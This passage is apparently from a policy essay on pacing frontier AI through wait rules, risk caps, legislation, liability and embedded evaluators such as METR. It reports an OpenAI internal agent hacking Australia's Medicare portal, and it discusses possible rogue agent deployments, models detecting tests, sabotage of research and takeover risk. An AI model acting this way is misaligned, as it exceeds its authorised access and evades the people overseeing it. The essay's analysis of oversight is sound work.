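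The steady 120-day cycle is also a doubtful assumption, because the worry about recursive self-improvement is that the cycle gets shorter. Suppose each generation takes 20% less time than the last. Five generations then take about 403 days without a wait and 778 with a 75-day wait. The rule adds 375 days, as before, but it now nearly doubles the total. A fixed wait therefore has the most effect when AI is improving fastest. People who doubt that AI will speed up its own development have less reason to object, because on their view the wait would slow development only a little.

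Companies could also look for ways around the rule. The rule covers models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a company might improve its models in steps too small to qualify. It might also save up chips and data during the wait and then move faster. Anthropic's version lets a new model do safety and security work immediately, so somebody has to decide which research is really about safety.

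Extra time is valuable only if people use it. Anthropic says its training delay helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, and that it is moving over 100 more technical staff from capabilities to safety and security work. These are the company's own figures, and a count of security issues does not show how serious they were, but they at least suggest that developers can use a delay productively.

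### The AI Futures Project's plan

After more than 1,000 frontier AI employees signed an open letter asking for tools to pace AI, the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, worked out a domestic plan in about a week. The plan, *How to pace the US frontier*, calls its proposals tentative, but they are more detailed than Amodei's about what an inspector would check.

The simplest option is a temporary pause, in which the government would order companies to use all their computing power to run existing models for outside customers. The companies would still earn revenue but could not train new models.

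A milder version would divide up the computing power. At least 70% would go to serving customers and 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for improving capabilities. Companies could relabel capabilities research as safety research, and regulators would struggle to tell them apart. To deter this, the plan would require companies to publish the code and results of their safety work, with a few exceptions. A company that mislabeled capabilities research would then pay for all of it and give the results to its competitors.

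The plan's alternative to dividing up computing power is closer to Amodei's speed limit. Companies would have to wait perhaps nine months after a model finished training before using it for AI research. That is three to four and a half times as long as Amodei's initial wait. If a company finished a new model every 120 days, its researchers would be using one two or three generations behind the newest. The public would probably get each model before the company's own researchers could use it, the reverse of the present order. The wait would also delay any opportunity for a model to sabotage research or shape its successor.

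The group prefers a legal cap on risk. Independent assessors would estimate the chance that a company's operations will cause an existential catastrophe over a coming period, and the government would require the company to stay below a limit. As an illustration, the group supposes that AI development at full speed carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and that the cap might reduce this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China. With three frontier companies, that would allow each one a risk of roughly 1% a month. The group notes that US aviation rules allow a one in a billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight-hour.

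A risk cap directly limits the danger people care about, and it would let a company go faster when it could show that this was safe. Amodei likes thresholds for the same reason. But the AI Futures Project admits that risk estimates are subjective, that companies would lobby the assessors and that a government could use the estimates against a company it disliked. Rules about computing power are cruder, but they apply to everybody equally and inspectors can check compliance. It seems sensible to start with what inspectors can count, as the plan suggests, because a new agency will not be good at judging existential risk in its first year.

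The group disagrees on when to start strict pacing. All its members want it in place by the time AI can fully automate coding, which their median forecasts put between 2027 and 2030. Some think it would clearly be good today and others think it would make little difference, but all favour trials now.

### Outlawing the most advanced AI

Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to outlaw the most advanced AI would go further than any of these schemes. A ban requires one decision, after which anyone who wants to lift it has to make the case for doing so, whereas pacing requires a regulator to keep judging whether each new model is safe enough. A ban also needs much less science, because inspectors would look for forbidden training runs instead of measuring how safe models are.

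Häggström compares AI development to driving in thick fog when the driver knows that the Grand Canyon is close but not where the edge is. He says Amodei proposes slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to about 50, a figure Häggström later revised to 85 after reading the November essay. Häggström advises stopping the car. The metaphor is fair if nobody can see the edge, but if tests can detect dangerous capabilities before they become catastrophic, the driver can see some way ahead and slowing down makes sense.

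Much of the disagreement is about those tests. Amodei says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe people could not build AI safely, so he and Häggström differ at least as much about the facts as about values. Anyone who thinks no available test could show that a superintelligent system is safe should expect an honestly applied threshold regime to become a ban anyway.

A ban faces serious practical objections. Legislators would have to define "most advanced", and a definition based on computing power would become outdated as methods improved. A ban would also forgo the medical and economic benefits that lead many people to prefer pacing. Some observers doubt that anyone would comply. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University, told Scientific American in June that a pause was "literally impossible" and that Elon Musk would never slow down. Musk endorsed a slower pace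 three months later, but the endorsement did not require him to slow down.

### What the law can do now

None of the most-cited AI laws in force in the United States lets a regulator set the pace of development. The California and New York laws mainly require disclosure, while the European Union can remove a model from its market.

| Law | Main duties of frontier developers | Can regulators stop training? | Can regulators stop release? |
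|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (2025) | Publish a safety framework, publish a report with each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state | No | No. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (2025, in force from January 2027) | Similar duties, with incident reports due within 72 hours | No | No. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones |
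| EU AI Act (2024) | Evaluate the most capable models, reduce systemic risks, secure the models and report serious incidents | Not directly. The Act exempts research and development before a model reaches the market | Yes, within the EU. The European Commission can tell a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and can fine it for refusing |

The American laws do a little more than require disclosure. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own published framework, so if a company promises there not to train past some threshold without safeguards, the state can enforce that promise. But the company writes the framework and may revise it if it publishes its reasons. New York's legislature passed a bill that banned companies from releasing a model if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on the understanding that amendments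 would bring it close to California's SB 53, and the amendments removed the ban.

Amodei argues SB 53 was worth having because it opened the way for stronger bills in other states. He says Anthropic played a key part in an Illinois law that he considers the strongest in the country.

The European Commission's power over releases is substantial on paper, but the Commission has held it only since August 2026, and using it depends on learning about problems in time. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* identifies a gap in the reporting rules. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to report "serious incidents" but defines that term only for AI systems, meaning models set up for a particular use. It is therefore unclear which incidents a company must report when they involve a model that has not been set up this way, and an escape from a test environment might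 well be one of the unclear cases.

Congress has been considering stronger powers. A bipartisan July bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). That power would do little about the ordinary speed of development. A draft that senators were negotiating in September comes closer to setting the pace. It would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026).

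International efforts are at an earlier stage, and the three described here cannot yet delay a model. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to use Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 to secure a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and independent checks. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked countries in November to develop a global framework within a year. The Next Web reported that six countries and ten companies had signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security that month. But the text sets no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

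### Preemption

The Senate draft would create new powers, but it would also override state AI laws. Such preemption has become one of the most contested issues in American AI legislation. The bipartisan House draft from June, by Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) specifies that the preemption applies to laws on AI development, which would include laws that set its pace. A safety group criticized the draft for doing too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

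There is a reasonable argument for federal preemption of state AI laws. A company trains one model for the whole country, so fifty sets of testing rules could conflict. The strictest large state would in effect set national policy, even though nobody outside that state had voted for its legislators. This is a serious concern for anyone who wants public bodies to set the pace because they have a mandate from voters.

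But the argument works only if the federal law is good enough to replace the state laws it removes. Three years is also a long time in this field, about nine generations of models at the pace in the example above. If Congress got the rules wrong, states could not correct them until the three years ended.

Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", with states free to go further in most areas. Mowshowitz agrees and would allow "only the narrowest of preemption windows" for frontier AI, covering the specific things the federal law already regulates. He is more open to national rules on ordinary matters such as deepfakes, content labels and child safety.

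The companies' own drafts have been less careful. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), from the Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, reviews OpenAI's proposal for federal regulation. It concludes that OpenAI specified the preemption of state law far more fully than the measurements, thresholds and assessors on which the rest of its scheme depended. If Congress adopted such a plan as it stood, the states would lose their regulatory powers before a federal replacement existed.

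Anthropic was similarly embarrassed this autumn, when Politico obtained a confidential bill the company had drafted. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that the bill would have let the government block a model only if the model threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. In effect, only the Commerce Department could have stopped a model, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill only kicks in*.

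Amodei has since admitted that the preemption language was too broad. He says the text was only an attempt to put the June framework into legal form for congressional offices that had asked for it, and that he had not read it himself. That may well be true, but it is an odd way to handle a subject he had publicly fought Congress over the year before. He has promised that Anthropic will judge state and federal bills by his five principles, with preemption mainly as a floor. Its response to the bills of 2027 will show whether it keeps that promise.

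### Liability

States can also sue without waiting for a new AI statute. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the Hugging Face attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. The case matters for pacing because, if the state wins, companies will know they can be liable for what a model does during testing, before its release.

Lawsuits are slow, though. California filed this one four months after the attack, about the length of one model generation in the earlier example, and a final judgment could take years.

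Lawsuits over AI harms are also hard to win. Amodei wants liability to depend on fault, so that a company pays when it has failed to take reasonable care. A victim would then have to show what reasonable care meant inside an AI laboratory, using records the company holds. The Senate draft might make that easier by establishing that developers owe a duty of care. In October a House Democrat floated a bill to help people harmed by AI sue its developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

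A court can sometimes order a defendant to change its practices as well as pay damages, so a successful suit could slow a company's next training run. Judges would then be making safety rules one case at a time, usually only after someone had been harmed.

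## The case for independent examiners inside the companies

Courts and regulators have to reconstruct what happened inside an AI company from the company's own records, often months later, while embedded evaluators would already be there. Amodei made them the first step of his plan because they let outsiders verify promises about pace. For example, nobody outside can see when a company starts using a new model for its own research, so without an examiner inside, the public has only Anthropic's word that it waited 14 days before doing so.

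Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that, until recently, outside testers often received only a finished model shortly before its release, too late to catch something like the Hugging Face attack. Apollo, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, adds that many risks depend on the company as much as on the model, for instance on whether the company's monitoring covers every place where its agents run. Models may also notice that someone is testing them, which makes good behaviour in a test less reassuring. Apollo hopes to become an embedded evaluator itself, so it stands to gain from these arguments.

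### The terms of the job

Each company currently picks its own examiners. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and mentions early talks with Hugging Face, the victim of July's attack. Anthropic also writes that evaluators should not own shares in the company they examine or depend on it financially.

Anthropic concedes that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no money for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of evaluation. Accenture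 also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI. It could survive without Anthropic, but such a large investment in a joint programme gives it reasons not to upset its partner.

Examiners inside a company can observe a model during training, follow the decisions about how to build and deploy it, and question employees directly. Six METR staff have had company equipment and workspace at Anthropic since October. Their access to internal tools is close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, according to 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*.

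METR publishes its own results, and Anthropic cannot veto them, as Boero stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). But the company can make METR black out certain sensitive findings, as EconoTimes notes in *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

The examiners have no power to stop anything. Amodei wants them to verify that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how well training is aligning the models. If METR discovered that a training run was dangerous, it could tell Anthropic's managers and, subject to redaction, the public. The managers would decide whether to halt the run, or a government agency could if Congress passed the legislation Amodei wants.

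This is one reason Gyges (2026) answers the title question of *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* with a flat "No." Gyges argues that METR has no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke, has too few people, and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of them. Gyges thinks METR would probably have to step aside under the rules for accountants, who generally may not audit people they have lived with or dated.

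These are serious objections to treating METR as a regulator, and Amodei invited them by comparing embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. They are weaker if METR's job is only to find out what is going on and tell people. That job requires access and the freedom to publish, and METR's record in 2026 gives some idea of how much of each it has had.

### Access and control in METR's 2026 work

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot that METR ran at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI at the start of the year. The report concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", groups of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made them very hard to shut down.

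METR disclosed what it did to keep the companies' cooperation. It let any of them drop out silently, rarely contested redactions and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that mattered little to its conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions, and each decision seems reasonable on its own. But an examiner who needs a company's goodwill to come back next year will tend to make such decisions in the company's favour.

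Two later studies looked at Anthropic's August risk report, in which the company assessed the dangers of its own models. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined one section of it on the old terms. In November, METR published a much deeper investigation of whether AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. The table compares these arrangements with the one that began in October.

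| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could see | What the company could do to the publication |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot at four companies, February to March | The most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and private information about how the companies used and monitored AI | Redact or anonymise private information, or withdraw from the pilot. No right to approve the public report |
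| Review of the misalignment section, October | Anthropic's internal version of the report and little else | Veto the review or redact any part. Anthropic did neither |
| Assessment of research acceleration, August to October | Scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and interviews, but not the unreleased models themselves | Redact any private information. METR could disclose that it had done so |
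| Embedded team, from October | Nearly everything open to Anthropic's own risk assessment team | Require some redactions. No veto |

OpenAI has moved more slowly. On 12 September Altman promised to match Anthropic's pledge to embed evaluators with the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, Apollo and Goodfire, for what it called a first phase. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that the assessors are well chosen and the work is valuable, but that the agreements do not give them the access Altman promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as meeting its commitments under the White House accord, which are weaker than Altman's pledge, and did not mention the pledge. Mowshowitz hopes the first phase will lead to evaluators being embedded as Altman promised.

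### Measuring acceleration at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the best evidence of what deep access can achieve. METR investigated whether, and by how much, AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The answer matters for pacing because recursive self-improvement is Amodei's first reason for slowing down, and outsiders could not easily check his claim that it had started.

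METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people working on the question from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did most of this before Anthropic gave METR employee-like access. Anthropic could refuse individual requests, though Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, writes that METR got more than it had expected.

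Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. A well-specified task has a clear goal and a result that somebody can grade. METR added that it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

Part of the estimate comes from benchmarks. Anthropic keeps its own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. METR found that these scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

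The interval understates the real uncertainty because it covers only the error in each model's score. When METR changed its assumptions about how task difficulty was distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. The data therefore support some acceleration better than the figure of two, which also rests on evidence that METR saw but could not publish.

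METR was confident that faster growth in training computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably mattered a good deal in late 2025. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each took a day or two to set up, and that they now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. In informal Slack polls, staff estimated on average that Anthropic's best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR sensibly gave these polls little weight, since a researcher who writes code 12 times faster still has to wait for the training run.

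Inside access affected the result. The scores of unreleased models make it hard to argue that Anthropic had made one jump and otherwise kept to its old pace. As Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, someone who looked only at released models could argue this. Mowshowitz also says that METR's team had not expected substantial acceleration. If so, the inside evidence changed the examiners' minds, which is some reason to think that they were not just confirming what Anthropic's chief executive had already announced.

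### What Anthropic redacted

Readers cannot fully check how METR reached its conclusions. METR says it could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR had negotiated the right to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

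Anthropic said that the redactions removed confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, one of its co-founders, acknowledged that they made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic's reason has merit, because a detailed account of how it doubled its speed would help its rivals do the same, which would be bad for anyone who wants to slow the field down. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and nobody outside the company can tell how much each motive counted. Mowshowitz reports that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might stop research from accelerating further. A regulator deciding how long companies should wait between models would want to see that analysis more than almost anything else in the assessment.

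Mowshowitz backs a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper for Congress to subpoena Anthropic and read the full version, which the public cannot see. This would keep the details from competitors and let someone other than METR judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

### The August risk report

METR also compared its findings with Anthropic's public statements. In August the company had reported a significant speed-up from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2". A private version of the report, which METR read, was less definite. It gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". According to Brinsa, METR calculated from figures in the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly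 two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

The difference between 1.97 and 2 matters because Anthropic's safety framework has a threshold at 2. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company crosses it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. She concluded from METR's account that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

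METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. In the same week, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. On 10 November, it said in an amended share-sale filing that it had met that threshold, based on what it expected from future models. METR's publication may have hastened this announcement, although Anthropic was clearly moving in that direction anyway.

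So the public had to wait almost four months, from mid-July to early November, for an independent opinion on whether Anthropic's models had passed a threshold the company had set. At the pace assumed in the previous section's example, a company finishes a new frontier model in about that time. Examiners who report this late can correct the record but do little to control the pace of that model's development. A fixed deadline for publishing and a duty to tell the government immediately would both help.

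METR has also found fault with less access. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the February edition of the report, in which Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion, partly because of evidence that had appeared since, but found the company's own evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a "no". An outsider with the right documents can catch errors like that, but only someone who had seen the private figures could have found that the public wording in August was more reassuring than the figures were.

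### How much an examiner can verify

Good access does not help much if nobody knows what to measure. Cotra (2026), also writing in a personal capacity, made this argument in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* a few weeks before METR finished its assessment. Cotra worries that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is ahead of the science. There are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies do not make safety claims precise enough for an auditor to confirm or refute. Accountants can check a balance sheet because they broadly agree on what belongs in one. Cotra therefore wants the evidence itself to be public, so that researchers can argue over it and standards can develop.

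Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that a developer state why it believes its models are safe, and that evaluators try to verify or falsify each claim and report publicly. Suppose a company claims that its monitors cover every internal agent. Six people with employees' access could look for an agent that the monitors miss, and finding one would refute the claim. A claim that a model has no hidden goals is much harder to test, and Cotra's objection still holds there. Apollo also warns that embedded evaluation "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions.

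### Licensed private regulators

All these arrangements depend on the company's consent. Governments could change that by licensing private examiners and giving developers a reason to submit to them, without building a large inspectorate of their own.

Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic, proposed a version of this called "regulatory markets" in 2019 and developed it in a 2023 paper. The government decides what outcomes it wants and licenses private regulators that show they can achieve them. Every company covered by the law must buy regulation from a licensed regulator of its choice. The regulators work out the detailed rules and tests, and compete on quality and price. The government supervises the regulators instead of the AI companies, and withdraws the licence of any that fail.

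For self-driving cars, the outcome might be a maximum rate of accidents. A regulator whose clients' cars kept crashing would soon lose its licence. Hadfield and Clark hoped that competition would draw money and technical talent into regulation, which governments struggle to do.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would make participation voluntary. Private bodies, again licensed and overseen by government, would certify that a developer meets a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would gain protection from lawsuits over harm that its customers cause by misusing its models. Ball doubts that a central regulator could keep up with the technology. Companies update their models almost weekly, and he notes that many legal thresholds written before "reasoning" models appeared would have missed those models, even though they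 were plainly at the frontier.

He would therefore have certifiers examine the whole company, including models that it uses only internally. That makes his scheme more relevant to pacing than one that covers only released products, since much of the acceleration METR studied happened before release. Ball also thinks certifiers could pass safety information between AI companies, which risk breaking antitrust law if they share it directly. This might ease part of the dispute between Amodei and Sacks, although an agreement to slow down together is a bigger legal problem than an exchange of test results.

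### Certification in exchange for liability

Ball's trade would protect certified developers from lawsuits only when a customer misuses their model. If a criminal used a certified developer's model to commit fraud, the victim could sue the criminal but not the developer. It would not have helped OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack, because no customer had misused a model.

A voluntary scheme can also demand no more from developers than its protection from lawsuits is worth to them. To use invented numbers, if a developer expects lawsuits over misuse to cost it $300 million a year and certification costs $50 million, it will sign up. But if the certifier then insists on a two-month delay that would cost $1 billion in sales, the developer will do better to leave and face the lawsuits. Opt-in certification can probably get companies to adopt better monitoring or security, but it is much less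 likely to get them to slow down unless courts start awarding enormous damages.

Amodei and Sacks both oppose giving up liability in return for oversight. Under Ball's scheme, a victim could lose a claim because a private body had misjudged the developer. Ball's side can answer that a certifier may prevent the harm. A compromise would let certification count in court as evidence of reasonable care, which the victim could rebut by showing that the developer had misled the certifier or ignored a known danger. Developers would gain less from this, so fewer might join.

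### The problem of lenient certifiers

Critics of both schemes can object that a developer that chooses its regulator will choose a lenient one. Strict certifiers lose business to lenient ones, and after a few years the lenient ones set the standard. The problem is worse at the frontier because there are so few companies. A certifier with three clients loses a third of its income when one leaves, so even an honest certifier will hesitate to fail a client.

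Hadfield and Clark would have the government oversee the private regulators, with the power to close bad ones. Ball also includes safeguards against a "race to the bottom". One strong safeguard would be to remove legal protection from every developer a certifier had approved if that certifier lost its licence. Developers would then have a reason to avoid certifiers known to be lenient, because a certifier's failure would expose them to lawsuits. The government could also assign certifiers to companies, or rotate them every few years, and pay them from a levy on the whole industry so that no client could threaten their income.

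These replies work well for frequent harms. If a certifier's clients leaked customer data more than other companies did, officials would notice within months. But the replies work badly for the disasters that pacing is supposed to prevent, because a lenient certifier and a strict one would have the same clean record until the first catastrophe. The government would have to judge certifiers by their methods, which would require much of the expertise it hoped to buy in. It might also hesitate to revoke a certifier's licence if that would immediately strip a leading AI company of its protection.

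Assigning certifiers to companies and funding them through a levy therefore seems more important than having them compete. This would give up part of what Hadfield and Clark wanted from a market, but several certifiers could still try different methods on different companies, which is the kind of experiment Ball has in mind.

### Signs of independence

Formal rules are the easiest part of an examiner's independence to check. An independent examiner holds no shares in the company, has enough other income to survive losing access, and can be dismissed only with the approval of someone outside the company. It also publishes a list of what the company refused to show it. METR meets some of these conditions at Anthropic. It takes no fee and it disclosed the redactions, but its access depends on Anthropic's permission.

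Repeating the review would provide better evidence. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes. METR's social ties would matter much less if a second team with different funding and no friends at Anthropic read the same unredacted evidence and also arrived at a figure of about two.

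How the examiners behave when their findings hurt the company would be even more telling. METR published its unwelcome criticism of the August report within a week or so of finishing its investigation, just before Anthropic sold shares to the public, which counts in METR's favour. But METR's main finding, that AI is speeding up AI research, supported what Amodei had been saying since September. A harder test will come when an embedded team believes a model is unsafe, the company wants to release it, and a competitor has just released a better one.

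## Who knows enough to set a limit

If an embedded team thinks a model is unsafe and the company that built it disagrees, someone has to decide whose judgment counts. The company can argue that its staff understand the model best, and they do know most about what an unreleased model can do. But they know only part of what determines how much harm it could cause, and they have no special expertise in how much risk society should accept.

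### What unreleased models can do

On 4 December 2026 Anthropic published data on three unreleased internal models, from August, September and November. According to the Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, then Anthropic's strongest released model. METR had seen scores for unreleased models during its work at Anthropic, but the data gave most outsiders their first look at these models, which were by then up to four months old.

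The companies admit that outsiders see very little. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, proposes that companies report how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how they divide their computing power. In the same month, Lehane (2026) wrote on behalf of OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that frontier companies "largely set their own rules" for managing the risks.

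Much of this advantage comes from secrecy rather than skill. A competent outsider with the same model and records could learn most of what the staff know about the model's abilities, as METR's researchers did at Anthropic. If a company could share what it knows, outsiders' lack of that knowledge is a weak reason to let the company decide alone.

Insiders also miss things. OpenAI took weeks to document that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government website.

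### The Medicare breach

Services Australia is the government agency that runs Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the breach from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament in November. Early on 19 June, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one government institute, it hacked into Medicare's statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models.

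OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, 54 days later, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, after another 29 days, OpenAI emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for cybersecurity tips from the public. It said it had found no evidence of access to patient records or personal information.

Nobody at Services Australia noticed the email until the next afternoon. The agency confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September, and the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it nine days after the email was sent. So the government was slow too, though those nine days were a small part of the three months it took for news of the breach to reach the prime minister's office.

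Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for both the unauthorised access to government websites and its response.

The timing was also awkward because the email went out on the day OpenAI published Lehane's essay, 9 September in the United States (2.42 a.m. the next day in eastern Australia). The essay argues that the law should require companies to give "prompt written notice" to organisations whose security their models get around. That is a good rule, but OpenAI had been breaking it in spirit until that day.

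A regulator that relies on companies to report problems voluntarily may learn of them months late, which is nearly a full model generation at the pace assumed earlier. But OpenAI's executives could not have slowed down in response to the breach either until someone at the company had found it. Companies run so many agents that they can have the records without knowing what is in them. Better monitoring and a legal deadline for reporting would help both companies and regulators, and neither requires a regulator to understand models better than their developers do.

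### How dangerous a capability is

The harm a capability can do depends on the world as well as the model. A model that can break into a poorly defended company network is a serious threat if most companies have poor defences and a minor one if they don't. AI developers have no special knowledge of how well hospitals and power companies protect themselves, or of which criminals and foreign states would use such a model, and security agencies often know more about these things.

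Biological risks are similar. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes a test in which novices act out the main steps of a biological attack, some with a model's help and some without. The difference in success between the two groups measures how much the model helps. Designing such a test well requires people who know how attacks work, and many of them work for governments.

Britain has partly combined the two kinds of expertise. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports tests on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, one of several that the institute built in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to complete an easier simulation of a small, weakly defended network. Zero Energy has stronger security, and its designers did not plant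 a way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra still broke into it without human help in every run they completed. The company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and that the quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50 in computing. But it also stresses that the institute switched off the model's cyber safeguards, that no security team was defending the network, and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

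The missing defenders and the head start make the result less alarming for real companies. The missing safeguards matter less to decisions about pacing than they might seem to, because companies sometimes run internal agents without the safeguards they give customers, as happened with the agent that broke into the Medicare portal.

Models that detect signs of testing are a problem for government examiners as well as companies. In 2025, when Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 with help from the British institute and Apollo Research, the model's responses sometimes included remarks that it was probably being tested. These remarks don't prove that the model behaved better because it detected signs of testing, but neither companies nor government examiners can rule this out.

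A public body produced the Zero Energy result, which a company deciding its own pace would want to know. That is fairly strong evidence against the view that only insiders can understand frontier models. It is weaker evidence that governments in general can, because few have an institute like Britain's, and even Britain's needs developers to hand over unreleased models.

The public bodies also started with very different resources. The British government announced an initial £100 million in 2023 for the task force that became the institute. Congress allowed up to $10 million for the institute's American counterpart in 2024. The European Commission's AI Office had just over 125 staff in 2025, many of them lawyers and policy specialists. For comparison, Anthropic and Accenture each expect to spend an average of $200 million a year on embedded evaluation.

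The textbook chapter *National Governance* describes two problems: regulators often lack people who can evaluate advanced AI (an "expertise gap"), and AI changes faster than regulators usually work (a "temporal gap"). Britain's institute has tried to narrow the expertise gap by opening an office in San Francisco, where many of the people it wants to hire live.

A government without good tests can still intervene, but it will be guessing. In June 2026 the White House asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of approved partners before any wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) calls this the first such request to an American AI company and reports that officials were still building their framework for testing models. The British institute later found that GPT-5.6 Sol could not break into Zero Energy. The request may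 still have been justified, since a model can be dangerous without that ability, but officials had no settled way to show that it was.

### Who has predicted AI progress best

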